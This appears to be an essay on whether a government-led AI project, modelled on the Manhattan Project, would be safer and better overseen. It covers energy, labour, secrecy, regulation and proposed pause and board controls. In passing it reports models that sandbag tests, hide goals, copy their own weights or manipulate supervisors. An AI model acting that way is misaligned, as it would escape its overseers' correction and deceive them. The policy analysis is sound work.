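Labour might be the tightest of these constraints. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports a workforce of more than 5,000 at the 1.2 GW Abilene site. At the same ratio, 18.5 GW would need about 77,000 workers, slightly more than the population of wartime Oak Ridge. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so there are enough workers, and high pay would attract many of them for a few years. But they would come from other building sites, just as Allis-Chalmers's extra machinists came from another plant in 1944.

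Local opposition to data centres may be increasing a government's advantage over private companies. In November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy executives told analysts that month that the midterm elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders from data centres. They may be right, because a developer who loses one site can often find another. But if refusals spread, companies will run short of good places to build, while the government will still own land at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth. The 10 GW that the Energy Department plans at Portsmouth would cover the smaller version of Berg and Ho's project and just over half of the larger one. A federal site still needs transmission lines across other people's land,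 however, and local voters can still object.

Over a longer period, a government could also raise output. Manufacturers hold back from building new factories mainly because they fear orders will dry up, and a promise to buy turbines and transformers for 10 or 15 years would remove much of that fear. The AEC's 25-year contract for Portsmouth's electricity worked in much the same way. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations needed to plan three to five years ahead. The factories would have to be built before the turbines, so purchase guarantees signed in early 2027 would probably add little electricity before the 2030s. Until then, a national project would get most of its equipment from orders that other buyers had placed.

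## Would a government-led AI project be safer and better overseen?

Much of the case for a national AI project rests on safety and control, since it would add little equipment at first. It could stop American companies from racing one another, and it could probably guard its models better than they do. It would be better overseen only if Congress gave someone outside the project the power to block its decisions. Hardly anyone had that power over the Manhattan Project.

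### The case for central control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led AI project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. He thought this could happen without outright nationalization. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. This would give private firms a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons production, where they make parts but may never possess a finished weapon.

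Aschenbrenner's first concern is that superintelligence "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO". He argues that courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for a very long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days. Aschenbrenner also wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, so that Congress is not kept uninformed as it was about the Manhattan Project.

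His second concern is theft. He thinks no private company can keep a model's weights from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. A scale of five security levels that RAND drew up in 2024 gives firmer support. No company had then reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and stopping a foreign state would take a higher level still.

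A merged project could also slow down when it needed to. Aschenbrenner wants the option to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which separate companies could do only by agreement. But he also wants the project to beat China, so it would end the race between companies while continuing the one between countries. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

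In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together with companies, at sites with extensive security. He expects this to be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one state or one technology giant. Partners would join partly to get advanced chips. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and only then absorb other projects. An ally's government could also object to a risky decision without being accused of disloyalty, which few people inside the Manhattan Project could do. However, Belfield thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

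Others want public ownership because the public has no say at present. Ackerman, a journalist, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men. He writes that people outside the labs cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies and should pay their owners nothing. But the act no longer allows requisition, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

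Sanders makes a similar argument about democratic input in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but would leave the other half in private hands. Public ownership might be cheaper after a crash, as the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders suggest in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic began by promising to be more trustworthy than the market, and that market incentives then changed them.

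Even Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Public ownership does not guarantee public control, though its advocates tend to assume it does. The government owned all of the Hanford nuclear site, but families nearby did not learn about its releases of radioactive iodine for four decades.

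### The case against it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. China would then have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it finished. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. The project would need so much power and construction that hiding its progress is unlikely to work. And if China held back because it thought it could still win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

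Much of this danger does not depend on state ownership, since a private superintelligence in San Francisco would presumably frighten Beijing too. But a declared state programme would make the intention plainer, and concentrating the work would reduce the number of targets an attacker would have to hit.

Katzke and Futerman also deny that the race is inevitable. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

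Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine, but that threshold depends on numbers chosen for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. In both cases, it matters a great deal whether each country can check what the other is doing, and a project built on secrecy makes that harder.

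Katzke and Futerman also worry that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Aschenbrenner fears the same thing from company bosses, so the disagreement is about whether existing institutions could restrain a government that had superintelligence. He relies on those institutions' long record, while Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could effectively limit so much power.

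The wartime history gives some support both to those who expect government to oversee AI well and to those who doubt it. Roosevelt and Truman both dropped their questions about Hanford after assurances from the War Department, but within a year of Japan's surrender Congress had put the atomic programme under civilian commissioners. This recovery of oversight may be a poor guide to AI, which, unlike an atomic bomb, could be used to monitor a programme's critics or replace staff who refuse an order.

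Gibbons, a specialist in nuclear policy, gives another reason why a president would not obviously be a better person to put in charge of AI than a company's chief executive. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to order a nuclear first strike alone, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, is more worried about ordinary politics. Officials with a stake in an AI company could influence what its models tell people. He notes that the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Companies would also compete for official favour instead of customers. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. His objections apply more strongly to government shares in companies that serve the public than to a closed project that trains a few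 models for defence. He says almost nothing about how private companies would prevent theft or loss of control.

Opposition comes from both left and right. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called Senator Sanders's plan for government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that taking half the companies' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that employers want AI to cheapen labour, and that public ownership would not change this.

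### Would secrecy hide hazards from other developers?

At Y-12, chemists handled enriched uranium without knowing of a danger that physicists at Los Alamos understood. A classified AI project could likewise leave everyone outside it unaware of dangers its own researchers had found. If they learned that a common training method taught models to hide their abilities during tests, universities, smaller companies and foreign labs using that method would need to know. But publishing the finding might reveal to a rival how the project trained its own models.

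So far, much of this knowledge has been public. Hastings-Woodhouse cites published experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or concealed their goals, and Anthropic posted one of those studies on its website.

The government's recent behaviour is less reassuring. In August 2026 it met the largest AI companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, but it kept the text private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A month later a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to new models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

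Some evidence points the other way. An executive order in June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. But information about software flaws is easier to share, because the people at risk can fix them and a fix reveals little about the AI that found the flaw. Findings about the models are closer to the physics that the Army wanted to keep from Y-12's staff. The Army gave way there because Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. A small AI company would have no such leverage over a national project.

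### Would the state judge its own models?

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and it approved one near Detroit despite its own advisers' doubts. A government that built frontier AI would have the same conflict of interest from the start. Currently, the government can examine AI companies as an outsider, even if it often chooses not to.

Private developers also try to influence the rules that apply to them. According to Ackerman, a draft bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion of damage. He overstates the bill's effect when he treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, since other laws would still cover smaller harms. But he is right that a company should not set the threshold at which others can stop it.

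Regulators can also come to share the interests of the companies they regulate. Thierer, writing for R Street, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who described this problem in 1971 and later ran the board that regulated American airlines. Kahn found the board so closely tied to the airlines that he helped abolish it, and an agency that owned the airlines would probably not have been stricter.

Congress could separate running the project from regulating it, as it did for civilian reactors in 1974. It might have to do so before the project began. Officials who had spent $100 billion on a training run would be reluctant to accept a regulator that could cancel the next one, and members of Congress with data centres in their districts might agree with them.

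### Would deadlines remove the time for testing?

During the race to build the atomic bomb, Hanford's managers did not wait as long as they could have for the radioactive iodine in their fuel to decay before processing it. The AI equivalent of this wait is the time between finishing a model and using it, when staff look for dangerous abilities and decide whether to train a bigger model. More chips speed up some of this work because many tests can run at once. They don't speed up the part that depends on people understanding odd results, and an impatient manager will be tempted to cut that part.

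A central project would have one safety advantage over competing companies, because it could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying about a domestic rival. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that companies' safety policies are vulnerable to competition, and that Anthropic's let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was pulling ahead. By Berg and Ho's estimates, pooling the country's chips would give the project about a year's growth in computing power. The project could use that year for four three-month pauses, or skip the pauses and build the next model sooner.

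Aschenbrenner imagines an AI project with ambiguous safety measurements that a three-month delay would help clear up. Its leaders then learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and they must decide whether to delay. He admits he is not confident a government would handle this well, though he expects startups to do worse.

Poor intelligence makes such choices worse. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the haste. The risks the project accepted included a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. She sees a similar misjudgment in the reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis found that the model's performance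 was predictable from existing trends.

DuPont's spare tubes at Hanford are the best counterexample. The company could insist on them because the government needed DuPont's engineers. Today's AI companies would have similar leverage in a joint venture, at least until the project hired their staff.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

A uranium plant made one product, and its engineers could specify the weight and purity of the metal they wanted. Nobody can specify a frontier model so precisely. Its developers learn what it can do partly by testing it after training, and they sometimes find abilities they did not expect. A model can also be dangerous before it is released. Enriched uranium could kill workers who handled it carelessly, but a model could cause harm through its own actions. Hastings-Woodhouse lists models that copy their own weights to other computers, manipulate the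 people supervising them or speed up AI research until humans can no longer follow it.

Safety rules for uranium also rested on physics that people understood. Feynman could calculate how many boxes of uranium could safely be stored in a room. American regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. No comparable method exists for AI, so a project could tell its staff about every hazard it found and they might still not know what was safe. That weakens the most hopeful lesson from Y-12, where a short briefing largely solved the problem.

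Gibbons stresses that the danger from AI mostly comes after a model is released, when people use it for biological weapons, cyber attacks or fraud. Nuclear weapons have no comparable public release. Keeping the most capable models within government would deny them to criminals, but also to the millions of ordinary users who notice faults that closed testing misses.

Finally, the public already depends on AI models. Households had no use for enriched uranium in 1942, so the Army could take over the whole field without disrupting consumers. A government that took over the AI companies would have to decide who could keep using their products, and for what. Thierer's worry about political control of speech has no real parallel in the atomic programme.

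AI is also harder to inspect. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but permitted and forbidden calculations in a data centre leave no physical traces that would tell them apart.

### Seven safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse's September 2025 paper contains the most detailed plan for making such a project safer. She takes no position on whether the project should exist. The seven features she proposes draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she does not name the experts, say how many there were, or explain how she chose them. The features therefore depend more on her own arguments and on precedents from other industries than on measured agreement among experts.

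Information escalation comes first, because technical staff will usually notice a danger before their leaders do. Teams would report regularly, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities or effective compute, which includes improvements in algorithms, grew by a set factor. OpenAI's threshold was a doubling, Anthropic's a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. If a project worked its way up to a run 500 times larger than any before it, a doubling rule would trigger eight rounds of tests and a factor-of-six rule only three. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

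Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel, with a representative speaking for them so that they stayed anonymous.

The pause protocols would let any technician stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. One designated colleague would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to persuade people. The technician might have to justify the halt to two internal teams within an hour, and if they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this right, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

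Before each major step, such as starting a training run or letting a model help with research, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the step is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it.

She models the board's membership on the outside safety board for nuclear weapons plants, which has independent experts nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Unlike that board, hers could refuse permission. She contrasts her board with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised on the use of the bomb. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding.

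The table matches each feature with the nearest failure in the atomic programmes.

| Feature | What it would add | Nearest historical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Fixed reports, urgent messages and protected dissent | Y-12's chemists did not know about chain reactions |
| Pause protocols | A right to stop training, and a safety case before going on | Nobody outside Slotin's group could stop his experiment |
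| Board oversight | Experts who can refuse a new training run | The AEC approved the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts |
| Audit and risk monitoring | An inspector general, and a separate team that estimates risk | Hanford's operators judged their own releases |
| Geopolitics division | Estimates of rivals' progress by people not building AI | Inaccurate estimates of German progress drove the haste |
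| Verification project | Ways to check a treaty that limits AI | The Green Run imitated a Soviet plant that Americans could not inspect |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI may speed up its own development | None |

The reporting rules send warnings up to the leadership, but at Y-12 the experts already understood the danger and the workers did not. A government-led AI project would also need a way to pass warnings down to its workers. The right to pause would have done little for Daghlian or Slotin, who knew the risk and had grown used to it. A safety case might have helped them more, because someone else would have had to read it.

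None of the seven gives a voice to people outside the project, such as the families downwind of Hanford. The nearest thing is the Defense Department's inspector general, who reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security, an exception that officials in 1949 would surely have applied to the Green Run.

Past energy mobilizations offer no precedent for the plan to automate research, because a uranium plant could not improve its own design. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to do 30 times as much checking to keep up, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

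She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to stop for a while, and she thinks it should. But the US-China commission wanted a project so that the US would develop advanced AI before China, and the officials most likely to launch one may be especially reluctant to accept such pauses.

### How the private arrangements compare

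In late 2026, the alternative to a central project is a set of voluntary promises, chiefly the September White House accord. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signers. The White House has considered making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On 3 December the companies and the government's task force set the first deadlines. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and January deadlines cover standards for internal controls and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

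Auditors whom the company chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient, and they can't stop a model even if they find a serious problem. Their audits would still provide more outside scrutiny than the Army allowed in the 1940s, when it usually kept state inspectors and insurers off its sites.

Some companies already let outsiders look at private data. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based partly on the company's internal figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Secrecy is therefore a problem even without a state project. But METR could publish its conclusion and say that evidence was missing, which Segrè and Feynman could not do about Oak Ridge until long after the war.

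Companies can also choose to wait. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably small because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have not paused.

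A central project could make the whole American industry pause at the same time, which no single company can do. That is probably the best argument for having one. Chinese developers could still continue unless the two governments had an agreement that each could verify.
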